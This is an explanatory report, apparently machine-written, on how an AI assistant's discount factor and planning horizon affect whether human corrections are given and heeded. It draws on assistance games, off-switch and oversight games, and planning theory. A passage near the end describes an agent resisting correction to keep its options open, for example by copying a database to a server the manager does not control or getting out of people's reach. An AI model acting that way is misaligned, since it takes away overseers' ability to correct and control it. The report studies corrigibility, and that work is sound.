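# How an AI assistant's planning horizon affects whether human correction works

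## Discounting, planning horizons and human correction

An AI assistant that works over many steps has a planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. Human correction is any signal from a person that the assistant should change its action, plan or goal, including an order to stop. The two are connected because people usually correct a mistake some time after it happens. An assistant that gives little weight to distant outcomes has little reason to prepare for a late correction. People who discount the future this way also have little reason to make the effort to correct the assistant.

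Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a report on quarterly sales. The work takes about forty steps, each a single action such as a database query, a file edit or a message. The assistant assumes "quarterly" means calendar quarters, but the manager means fiscal quarters, which at this company begin a month later. After ten steps the assistant saves a first table to a shared folder, where the manager could see the mistake. The correction delay is the number of steps between the assistant's choice and the moment a correction begins to change its behaviour, so it is ten if the manager writes back at once. If nobody looks, the assistant spends thirty more steps on charts and commentary based on the wrong figures. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent, which spends thirty actions on the wrong table before the confusion over quarters is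 discovered.

### Rewards and the discount factor

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, which Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the standard formulation of sequential decision-making in AI. A state describes everything that bears on what happens next: here, the files and messages so far. An action is what the assistant does at one step, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward is a number that scores a step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The best policy has the highest expected value of the discounted sum

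r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value.

| Discount factor | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A delay of ten steps, as in the manager's case, reduces the value of a reward by about a tenth for an assistant with γ = 0.99 and by nearly two-thirds for one with γ = 0.9. Suppose the assistant must choose between a reward of 1 for a correct report at step 40 and a reward of 0.1 for a table of any kind at step 10. With γ = 0.9, the table is worth 0.035 at the start and the report 0.015, so the assistant chooses the table. With γ = 0.99, the table is worth 0.09 and the report 0.67, so it chooses the report.

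The person also has a discount factor, δ, which works the same way. Because every step multiplies by the same factor, two future rewards keep their relative weight as they draw nearer. This isn't true of hyperbolic discounting, which puts extra weight on the present. Designers choose the assistant's γ for a training objective or a planning program, but a deployed language model has no such setting inside it, so describing one as having γ = 0.99 is a way of modelling its behaviour.

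### Four meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" covers four different quantities in this field, and an assistant can be long on one and short on another.

The effective horizon is the number of steps beyond which discounting makes rewards too small to matter. It is roughly 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm that depends on the precision wanted. Without the logarithm, the three discount factors in the table give horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

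Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent computes, whatever its discount factor. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant chooses moves by tree search, simulating sequences of actions and their results before it takes one. When the researchers switched the search off after training and let the neural network pick each move directly, the assistant and a simulated partner completed 80.2% of the target house on average, compared with 79.8% with the search. The network had already learned what the search could add. An agent may therefore act in ways shaped by long-run rewards even if it computes no steps ahead when it chooses.

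Episode length, the number of steps before the environment resets, also limits the horizon in training. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) used γ = 0.996, which gives an effective horizon of about 250 steps, but their episodes lasted only 20. Even the last step kept over 90% of its weight, so episode length was a tighter limit than discounting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chat model on people's ratings of its answers, covers a single step of interaction because the conversations that raters compare differ only in the assistant's last message, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out.

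News reports mostly use "horizon" for a fourth quantity, the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the usual measure, which is how long human experts need for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The figure was then about 110 minutes for leading models. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

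This measure expresses the difficulty of a task, not an agent's patience or endurance. METR explains on the question-and-answer page of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it is not the time an agent can act on its own, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Test conditions also affect the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the same Astra model at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it cannot write out its reasoning, though on a different set of tasks.

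The more serious gap for the manager's problem is in what the tasks leave out. METR built its earlier suite from self-contained, well-specified tasks, in which a misread request should be rare. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) added that none of the tasks involved several rounds of interaction with a person. The November update included more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A model that can do a week's work may therefore do much of it based on a misread request, and its score is little evidence of how it would respond to a correction partway through.

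### When a correction takes effect

The manager's correction changes the report only if the manager gives it, it arrives while the outcome can still change, and the assistant acts on it. Suppose the manager writes back in half of such cases, the message arrives in time in half of those, and the assistant then complies nine times in ten. These chances multiply, so the correction takes effect in fewer than one case in four.

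Whether a person gives a correction depends partly on their discount factor, δ. Hadfield-Menell describes a first-time user of a coffee-making robot who can either name today's drink or spend five minutes telling the robot what kinds of coffee to make in general. Only the value of future cups can justify the five minutes, so a person who ignores the future will name a drink each day instead.

Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly, though for clarification, meaning information that was missing from the request. They removed a necessary detail from task instructions and had a program supply it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected number of actions. By then the agent had usually acted on a guess, so the late message works much like a correction. They ran 84 such task variants more than 6,000 times in total, on four models from late 2025. In one set of short tool-use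 tasks where the missing detail was the goal itself, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 with no clarification and 0.80 with full instructions from the start. Clarification raised it to 0.78 at the 10% mark, 0.50 at 30% and 0.44 at 50%, but made no difference from 70% on.

The manager's ten steps out of forty fall between the 10% and 30% marks, where most of the benefit disappeared. The comparison is loose, because these tasks took only 6 to 20 actions and each average rests on a small number of cases. The effect of help also depended on what kind of detail was missing. When agents lacked a data source, help at the 10% mark raised success from 0.33 to 0.46, while help at the 90% mark lowered it to 0.25. When they lacked a rule or threshold in software-repair tasks, help at the 90% mark still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. The paper's abstract goes further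 than these results, claiming that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking.

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment. In their model, the value of a clarification at time t is at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Taken literally, this bound is too low for the manager's case. If all ten steps depend on the wrong quarters, C equals 1 and the correction has no value, even though the assistant could still regroup the figures. The bound fits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending the report to investors.

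Even a prompt correction can fail at the last condition without any disobedience. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the example of a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks, where only the person knows which shape is right. At one point, a block on the side suits both shapes and a block on top suits only the wrong one, so the person places a block on the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone and choose at random among the moves that suit their goal. On that assumption, the side block is twice as likely under the right shape as under the wrong one. If the robot initially gave the right shape probability b, it now gives it at most 2b/(1+b), which is less than one-half when b is below one-third. The robot then finishes the wrong shape, and no move available to the person prevents it. A higher γ would not help,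 because the fault lies in how the robot interprets the person. A robot that treats each move as a deliberate hint avoids this failure.

### Obeying and weighing

Some assistants obey by design. In the manager's case, software around the model could halt it whenever a message arrives and replace the old instruction with the new one. The discount factor γ then doesn't affect whether the assistant complies, although it can still affect what the assistant does in the ten steps beforehand. Other assistants decide whether to obey by comparing what they expect from heeding the correction with what they expect from carrying on, and only in these assistants can γ change the decision. Language models trained to follow instructions don't fit neatly into either group, since training makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it.

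The case for a robot weighing orders rather than always obeying them is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell shows, in a model of a robot that receives orders, that the robot can do better than the person only by sometimes deviating from them. If the manager's message named the wrong fiscal year, strict obedience would produce a second wrong report. The case against weighing, from the same analysis, is that a robot whose picture of the person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. A weighing robot that is uncertain about the goal has a reason to seek oversight, and how strong that reason is depends on how often the person chooses badly. The best-known model of this trade-off is the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person shut it down.

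### Assistance games

Most formal work on assistants that weigh corrections uses the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined in its current form. A person and an assistant act in the same environment, and each observes the other's actions. They share one reward function, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the goal. Only the person observes θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates those probabilities from what the person does. Together they try to maximise the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. In the manager's case, θ determines which quarters count, and a message about fiscal quarters is an action in the game. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, without a separate reward for teaching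 or learning.

Corrections of this kind work in practice, at least on a small scale. Laidlaw and colleagues developed a Minecraft assistant using an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too tall. When the person broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

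Turner and colleagues studied the version closest to the manager's case. Their assistant learns nothing about the true goal until some step t, when the person reveals it fully and the assistant starts pursuing it. The person always gives the correction and the assistant always adopts it, so two of the three conditions hold by assumption. The remaining question is how the assistant should behave before the correction. Turner and colleagues prove that a policy's value splits into the reward it can expect before the correction, averaged over the possible goals, and its ability to achieve whatever goal the person reveals. With rewards on a common scale, the second part has weight γ^(t+1). For a correction at step 10, that weight is 0.90 when γ = 0.99 and 0.31 when γ = 0.9. The more patient assistant has good reason to keep the monthly sales figures, because it can rebuild either kind of quarter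 from them. The less patient one puts over two-thirds of the weight on rewards before the manager's message.

Turner and colleagues' experiments, which also corrected the agent at step 10, gave mixed support for the cautious behaviour that the theorem favours. They compared a cautious agent, which is penalised for changing what it could later achieve, with one that simply pursues its initial reward. In a small grid world with a crate that the agent can push irreversibly into a corner, the cautious agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 randomly drawn goals. In another, where the agent has a pedestrian to avoid, the cautious agent scored higher on 493. They could not explain the difference.

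In all of these games, the person and the assistant share a single discount factor. The definition therefore excludes a manager with δ = 0.9 working with an assistant with γ = 0.99. Even though both want the same report, they can disagree about whether a correction ten steps late is worth the trouble.

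## What a delayed correction is worth to the person and to the assistant

A late correction requires work from both parties before it benefits either of them. The manager has to check the sales report and explain what is wrong with it, and the assistant has to keep its work in a form that it can still change. Two conditions, one for each party, show what happens when a patient assistant works with an impatient manager, or the reverse. These conditions are this report's own illustration, not a published result, but they use the same discounted sums as the models in the literature.

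### The two conditions

Suppose the manager spends effort c at the start of the job, for example by writing out the company's reporting conventions or by arranging to check the first table. If the assistant heeds the correction, its work improves by an amount b at every step from step d onwards. It does so with probability h. At the start, the correction is therefore worth this much to the manager:

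h(δ^d·b + δ^(d+1)·b + δ^(d+2)·b + …) = h·δ^d·b/(1−δ)

The correction is worth giving when c is less than this sum.

The assistant pays a cost k at the start to wait for a correction or to keep its plan reversible. In the manager's case, this means saving the monthly sales figures. If the manager corrects it with probability q, the correction is worth heeding when

k < q·γ^d·b/(1−γ)

The assistant here values the improvement b the same way the manager does. An assistant that judged the correction by its current goal might count it as a loss.

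In the table, b = 1, d = 10 and both costs are 5. It covers an assistant that always heeds a correction (h = 1) but receives one only half the time (q = 0.5). The last two columns give the longest delay at which the benefit still exceeds the cost.

| Discount factor | Benefit to the person | Benefit to the assistant | Longest delay worth giving | Longest delay worth heeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
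| 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 6 steps | none |
| 0.95 | 12 | 6.0 | 27 steps | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 90 | 45 | 298 steps | 229 steps |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the correction is not worth giving for the person or heeding for the assistant. At 0.95, it is clearly worth giving but only just worth heeding, and at 0.99 both are well worth the effort. Most of the difference between 0.9 and 0.99 comes from the long run of improved steps, which is worth ten times as much at 0.99. The lighter discount on the ten-step delay multiplies the benefit by another 2.6.

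The formula overstates the benefit when the job is short. The manager's report takes forty steps, so a correction at step 10 can improve only thirty of them. This lowers the person's benefit from 90 to 24 at a discount factor of 0.99, and from 12 to 9.4 at 0.95. The assistant's benefit at 0.95 falls to 4.7, so it no longer exceeds the 5 that the assistant gives up. A correction that also applies to next quarter's report would restore some of the lost benefit.

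The two parties may also face different delays for the same correction. A manager who waits for the first table and writes back sees the assistant change course at once, so d is zero for the manager. The benefit to the manager is 10 even at δ = 0.9, and the message is worth sending. But the assistant had to decide ten steps earlier whether to save the monthly figures. Impatience is therefore a bigger obstacle to preparing for a correction than to sending one. The exception is when the correction is slow to take effect, as when a user's feedback changes only the next version of a model.

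Robotics researchers already treat the effort c as part of how people correct machines. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) models a person pushing a robot arm as weighing a better path for the arm against their own effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) with 60 people who supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into holes. Greater physical effort correlated weakly with more precise corrections. A person can therefore sometimes get a better correction by working harder at it, so effort and benefit are not fully separate.

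### Patient and impatient pairs

The manager and the assistant can each be patient (a discount factor of 0.99) or impatient (0.9). The table uses the same costs and probabilities as the example above.

| | Patient assistant | Impatient assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Patient person | The person corrects and the assistant is ready for it | The person wants to correct, but the assistant has not prepared |
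| Impatient person | The assistant prepares for a correction that doesn't come | Neither makes the effort |

When the manager and the assistant are both patient, the manager arranges the check and the assistant saves the monthly figures. Each does a little more work at the start, and the final report uses the right quarters.

A patient manager with an impatient assistant arranges the same check, but by the time it happens the assistant has discarded the monthly figures and would have to start again. The manager could change the assistant's decision by making a correction certain and early. If the probability of correction, q, rises from 0.5 to 1, an assistant with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 has reason to prepare for a correction up to six steps away. If q stays at 0.5, the assistant has no reason to prepare, however soon the correction would come.

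When an impatient manager is paired with a patient assistant, the assistant's preparation is wasted, because the correction is worth 3.5 to the manager but takes 5 in effort. Reducing the effort would help. If the assistant asked whether "quarterly" means calendar or fiscal quarters, the manager could answer in one word, and that effort might well be less than 3.5. The question would have to be even easier for a person with present bias, who gives extra weight to immediate effort.

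When the manager and the assistant are both impatient, the assistant is right to expect no correction, and the manager is right to expect no preparation. Together they save 10 units of effort but end up with the wrong report.

### How both sides can settle into no correction

The table treats h and q as fixed, but each depends on what the other party does. The manager estimates h from how the assistant has responded before, and the assistant estimates q from how often the manager has corrected it.

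Suppose the assistant can't use a correction unless it has prepared for one. If the manager expects the assistant to ignore corrections, then h is zero, the benefit of giving one is zero, and the manager says nothing. The assistant then has no reason to expect a correction, so it doesn't prepare, and the manager's low expectations are correct. Neither can do better by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It exists at every discount factor, so even two parties with a discount factor of 0.99 can be stuck in it.

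Patient parties also have a better equilibrium, in which the manager always corrects and the assistant always prepares. At δ = 0.99, each is about 85 better off there. To reach it, each needs some confidence in the other. With a cost of 5 and a delay of ten steps, the manager needs h above 0.06 at δ = 0.99 and above 0.42 at δ = 0.95, and the assistant needs q above the same thresholds. At δ = 0.9 the threshold exceeds 1, so no amount of confidence is enough. Patience therefore makes the bad equilibrium easier to leave but doesn't remove it. Designers can remove it for patient people by building software that halts the assistant and restores saved work whenever a message arrives, because h is then high whatever the assistant expects.

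*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a close parallel in a model where the person and the assistant share the same reward. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket will give way. The operator can't see the sensor data and knows only that such a move is dangerous 30% of the time. A safe move has a reward of 430 and a dangerous one −840, so the average is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Because the average is positive, the operator would let the robot proceed even if it asked for a check. Asking would reduce the reward by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

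That failure happens because the operator doesn't treat the robot's question as evidence of danger, not because of discounting. If both parties understood that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, the operator would stop the dangerous move. Asking would be worthwhile if the robot saw more than a 100/840 chance, or about 12%, that this operator minds such accidents, and in the example the chance is 50%.

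The discount factor γ matters once the situation repeats. Tong considers an operator who ignores the robot's first question but takes it into account from the next round on. A robot that keeps asking then does better than one that never asks if the chance that the operator minds is above 0.12/γ. By the same arithmetic, if the operator took ten rounds to respond, the threshold would be 0.12/γ^10, which is 0.13 at γ = 0.99 and 0.34 at γ = 0.9. A robot with a lower γ therefore needs to be more confident that the operator minds before it starts asking. The operator can also learn from accidents without any questions, but only after stacks have fallen.

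Trained agents can find the better equilibrium, at least under favourable conditions. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a game in which the assistant chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. A correction happens only if the assistant asks and the person oversees. Asking has only a downside if the person isn't overseeing, and overseeing has only a downside if the assistant doesn't ask, so doing neither is also an equilibrium in this game.

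Overman and Bayati trained two learners, an assistant and an overseer, separately on a shared reward in a small grid world with lava. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. They then gave both roles to language models with 30 billion parameters, working on tasks with software tools such as email and payment services. At risky steps, the assistant asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer checked 99.8% of the time, while at safe steps both rates were below 4%.

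These learners had a much easier problem than the manager and the assistant have. In the grid world, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Either learner therefore had reason to cooperate if it expected the other to do so just 0.2% of the time, and both began by intervening in about half the steps. Corrections also took effect immediately. The experiments show that two learners can coordinate when they start far from the bad equilibrium, but they don't test whether a pair already in it can leave it.

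People seem to give up on assistants that don't respond to feedback. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. One stopped giving feedback when the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Others started a new conversation or fixed the output themselves. Sharma and colleagues call the process reciprocal because the assistant's failures lead people to give vaguer feedback or none, which leaves the assistant with less information to work from.

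The interviews don't separate a low h from a high c, because several people also said that explaining a mistake is hard. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues added interface aids that made feedback easier to express, and the 20 participants gave more and better feedback. This fits the idea that more corrections are worth giving when they take less effort. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) addresses h instead. It recommends telling users what their feedback will change, because people who see no clear benefit may not give any.

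The robot-arm experiment gives a different reason for silence. Participants missed 11% of the necessary corrections when the robot was usually wrong, but only 3% when it was usually right. A low h can't easily explain this, because the arm always moved where people pushed it. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, since people missed fewer corrections in the second half of the session. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the weaker robot the benefit of the doubt and waited to see whether it would fail. Whatever the cause, an assistant can't take a person's silence as proof that its work is right.

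### When the person reveals the goal late

Turner and colleagues' theorem about late correction covers the assistant's side of the problem in general. In their model, a delayed specification assistance game, a message reveals the goal at a random step t. The assistant knows the probability of each possible t and each possible goal.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the message takes the person no effort to send, is always true, and describes the whole reward function at once. It also assumes that the message's timing doesn't depend on anything the assistant does. In the terms used above, c is zero and h is one, so the theorem covers the assistant's preparation but not the person's decision. Real corrections are rarely so complete. Sharma and colleagues cite feedback to ChatGPT that consisted of the single word "wrong".

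In full, the value that Turner and colleagues derive for the assistant's interim policy, meaning its behaviour before the correction, is

(1−γ)·E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t·R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1)·POWER(s_t)]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the assistant passes through, and E is an average over the possible correction times and states. R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. The first term is the reward the assistant can expect before the correction. Only R̄ matters at this stage, because the assistant can't yet tell which reward function applies.

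The second term is the value of being able to respond. For each possible goal, POWER takes the best discounted reward the assistant could obtain from the next step onwards, then averages over the goals, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 scores 1. The factor 1−γ puts the first term on the same scale, so the weights on the two terms add up to 1. The proof splits the discounted sum at step t and uses the fact that the assistant follows the best policy for the revealed goal from then on.

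The numbers in this sales report example are invented. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want calendar or fiscal quarters, and reveals which at step 10. If the assistant builds a table of calendar quarters, it earns 1 per step if that is the right choice and 0 if it isn't, so it averages 0.5 before the correction. If the manager wanted fiscal quarters, the assistant would have to rebuild the table and could earn only 0.4 per step afterward, so the average it can earn after the correction is 0.7. If it builds a table of monthly figures instead, it earns only 0.3 per step at first, but it can earn 1 per step after the correction for either kind of quarter.

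| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on ability after the correction | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Value of the calendar table | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Value of the monthly table | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The impatient assistant builds the calendar table and the patient one builds the monthly table, although both have the same beliefs about what the manager wants and both will obey the correction when it comes. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.92.

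Turner and colleagues prove that at γ = 0, every interim policy is equally good. Rewards in their model depend on the current state, which the assistant's next action can't change, so an assistant that cares only about the present has no reason to choose one action over another. It doesn't prepare for a correction or avoid one.

At γ = 1 the first term disappears and only the ability to respond matters. Any finite wait is negligible compared with an unlimited future, so the assistant should preserve that ability even if it achieves nothing in the meantime. A manager would not want this from an assistant doing a forty-step job. If the assistant has no idea which states are better on average, only the ability to respond matters, whatever the discount factor. If every state leaves the assistant equally able to respond, it should follow its best guess about the goal.

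### A constant chance of correction

The theorem is easier to apply when the correction has the same probability p of arriving at each step. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption for a designer who knows only the average wait, 1/p steps, because it adds the least information beyond that average. Under this assumption, the assistant can't use the time it has already waited to predict how much longer it will wait.

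In this case, Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant can find its best interim policy by solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward in each state is

(1−p)·(average reward) + p·(average value of the best policy for the revealed goal)

and the discount factor is (1−p)γ instead of γ. The extra factor appears because a later step of the interim plan matters only if the person hasn't yet corrected the assistant. The simplification is useful in practice, since planning under uncertainty about the goal is intractable in general, while ordinary Markov decision processes are efficiently solvable.

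With γ = 0.999 and p = 0.01, the discount factor for the interim plan is 0.989. Its horizon is about 91 steps, compared with 1,000 without the prospect of correction. Turner (2022) calls this lower discount factor surprising in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same theorems. The lower factor doesn't make the assistant short-sighted overall, because the value of the best policy after the correction still uses the original γ, and the distant future therefore enters the calculation through the reward.

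The same set-up shows how heavily an assistant discounts a correction when it doesn't know the arrival time. The expected discount is the average of γ^t over all possible arrival times:

pγ/(1−(1−p)γ)

With p = 0.01, the average wait is 100 steps. The table compares this with a correction that always comes at step 100.

| Discount factor | Random time, average 100 steps | Always at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
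| γ = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The theorem's weight has one more factor of γ, which lowers the first figure to 0.07 and barely changes the others. A correction keeps half its value when the average wait is γ/(1−γ) steps, which is 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 steps at γ = 0.99. This wait is roughly the assistant's effective horizon with the logarithm left out.

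Random timing makes a correction worth much more to the impatient assistant because some corrections come early. About one in ten arrives within the first ten steps, when it still has substantial value at γ = 0.9. A manager who checks at random therefore gives this assistant more reason to prepare than one who always checks at step 100, although the average wait is the same. The assistant may still not prepare, because with b = 1 the random correction is worth about 0.8 to it, well below the preparation cost of 5 in the earlier example.

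### Keeping options open

In the grid-world experiments, Turner and colleagues' cautious agent used a method called attainable utility preservation. It received the ordinary reward for reaching a target square, minus a penalty for each action that, compared with doing nothing, changed how well it could pursue 20 randomly chosen goals. The comparison agent received only the ordinary reward.

Each agent's score was the reward from its first ten steps plus the best discounted reward still available from where it was at step 10. A program computed the second part, so neither agent had to respond to a correction. The table shows the cautious agent's score minus the other agent's.

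| Goal revealed at step 10 | Crate world | Pedestrian world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals, mean | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| 1,000 random goals, median | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the target without the side effect | +472 | +495 |
| The exact opposite of that goal | −2 | −20 |

The side effect, cornering the crate or bumping into the pedestrian, carried a penalty of 2. With a discount factor of 0.996, a penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500, so the large gaps are about the size that permanent damage would produce. Turner and colleagues were not surprised by these gaps, because they had designed the cautious method to pass such tests.

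The small losses in the last row are more informative because they show that the cautious agent lost little of its ability to pursue the opposite goal. A designer would need that ability if the original instructions had been badly wrong. On random goals in the pedestrian world, the mean was positive because of a few large gains, and the typical goal gave no advantage.

We can learn little about patience from the experiments, because every run used the same discount factor. Turner and colleagues also didn't derive the cautious method from their game. Turner's thesis does suggest setting the penalty to the odds of a correction at each step, p/(1−p). These odds fall towards zero as corrections become rarer, so an assistant that expects a correction only in the distant future has less reason to be cautious now. The experiments used a penalty of 0.01, which would suit an average wait of about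 100 steps rather than ten. This comparison is rough because the penalty in the theory has a slightly different form.

Turner and colleagues also warn that keeping options open can become a reason to avoid correction. An agent that shares an environment with people may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or it may go somewhere they can't easily reach. The sales assistant could protect its ability to produce any report by copying the database to a server the manager doesn't control. That would score well on POWER and make the assistant harder to correct. The theorem doesn't penalise this because it assumes that the assistant can't affect when or whether the correction arrives.

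One response is to rank obedience above keeping options open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an assistant with five separate objectives. Deferring to the person comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and finally doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, this assistant's best policy is always to wait for the person's decision. The result doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of q, so expecting silence gives it no reason to stop waiting.

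This design solves only the assistant's half of the problem. Nayebi also proves that an assistant can accept every correction and still do harm on balance. Nayebi's guarantee of a benefit assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever that would be better than letting it continue. But a manager with δ = 0.9 would not switch it off if that took an effort of 5 and the benefit came ten steps later, even if the assistant always obeyed.

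## How far ahead a planner needs to look

An assistant that weighs corrections needs computation to work out whether preparing for one is worthwhile. In the sales example, it would have to simulate saving the monthly figures, getting the manager's message ten steps later and writing the better report that follows. Every extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of possible futures. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) proves how deep such a search must go and how much computation it takes. The paper is about planning in general, so the claims below about correction are inferences from its theorems.

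### Sparse sampling

The algorithm needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. To choose an action, the planner builds a tree of simulated futures:

1. It tries each of the k available actions C times in the simulator and records the next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and so on, until the tree is H steps deep.
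3. It gives every state at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Working back up, it values each action at its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the C states that followed. Each state gets the value of its best action.
5. It takes the action with the highest value at the top, then builds a new tree from wherever that action leads.

With two actions and C = 3, there are 6 states after one step, 36 after two and about 60 million after ten.

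Kearns and colleagues prove that for any margin ε, this planner can earn within ε of the best possible discounted reward from every state. Its running time is on the order of (kC)^H. Neither C nor H depends on the number of states, so the result holds even when there are infinitely many states.

The tree can be thin because the planner needs only the average value of what follows an action. A sample can estimate an average well without covering most of the possible outcomes, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. The manager could word a correction in countless ways, but the planner needs to simulate only some of them.

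Even a "thin" tree can be enormous. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula in the theorem sets C at about 9 trillion, and (kC)^H exceeds 10^1,300, so nobody could run the algorithm with these settings. The theorem shows which quantities the amount of computation depends on, but practical planners use far smaller trees without the guarantee.

### Why the tree must be deep

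The planner can stop at depth H only if the rewards beyond it are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds Rmax, everything from step H onwards is worth at most

γ^H·Rmax + γ^(H+1)·Rmax + … = γ^H·Rmax/(1−γ)

Setting this equal to ε and solving for H gives the precision-based horizon:

H = log_γ(ε(1−γ)/Rmax)

The table uses Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, with depths rounded up.

| Discount factor | Precision-based horizon | Depth in the theorem | Simulator calls in a hard case |
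|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 101 | about 4 million |
| 0.95 | 104 | 248 | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,742 | about 10⁶⁹ |

Part of the increase comes from holding ε fixed while the total reward grows from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99. If the planner is instead allowed to lose 1% of the total in both cases, the horizons are 44 and 459 steps.

The theorem needs a greater depth than the simple formula because the planner makes a new choice at every step, and the losses add up. If each choice loses up to β, the whole sequence can lose β/(1−γ), or ten times β at γ = 0.9. Sampling errors inside the tree accumulate in a similar way. Kearns and colleagues therefore set a much stricter target for each estimate, λ = ε(1−γ)²/4, and a depth of log_γ(λ(1−γ)/Rmax).

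The last column comes from their argument that no planner can avoid exponential computation without further assumptions. The argument uses a binary tree in which one randomly chosen leaf holds a reward and every other state has zero reward. The planner can't tell where the reward is until it simulates the right path, so it has to try a large share of the 2^H leaves. The tree's depth is log_γ(ε), about 22 steps at γ = 0.9, because a single reward of 1 is discounted to ε at that depth. A late correction poses a similar problem if nothing before it indicates which early choice will lead to a reward.

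Some problems need smaller trees. If only N₀ states can be reached, the planner can merge duplicates, and the tree has at most about N₀·H states. If every action has a predictable result, one sample per action is enough and the tree grows as k^H. Sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root, which is still exponential in H.

### What a limited planner leaves out

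Suppose a correction affects rewards only from step 50. For an assistant with γ = 0.9, all rewards from then on are worth at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05, which is less than the margin of 0.1. The assistant can therefore ignore the correction and still count as near-optimal. But the theorem uses the assistant's discount factor. The same rewards could be worth about 60 to a manager with δ = 0.99, so a guarantee of near-optimal planning doesn't protect a manager who is more patient than the assistant.

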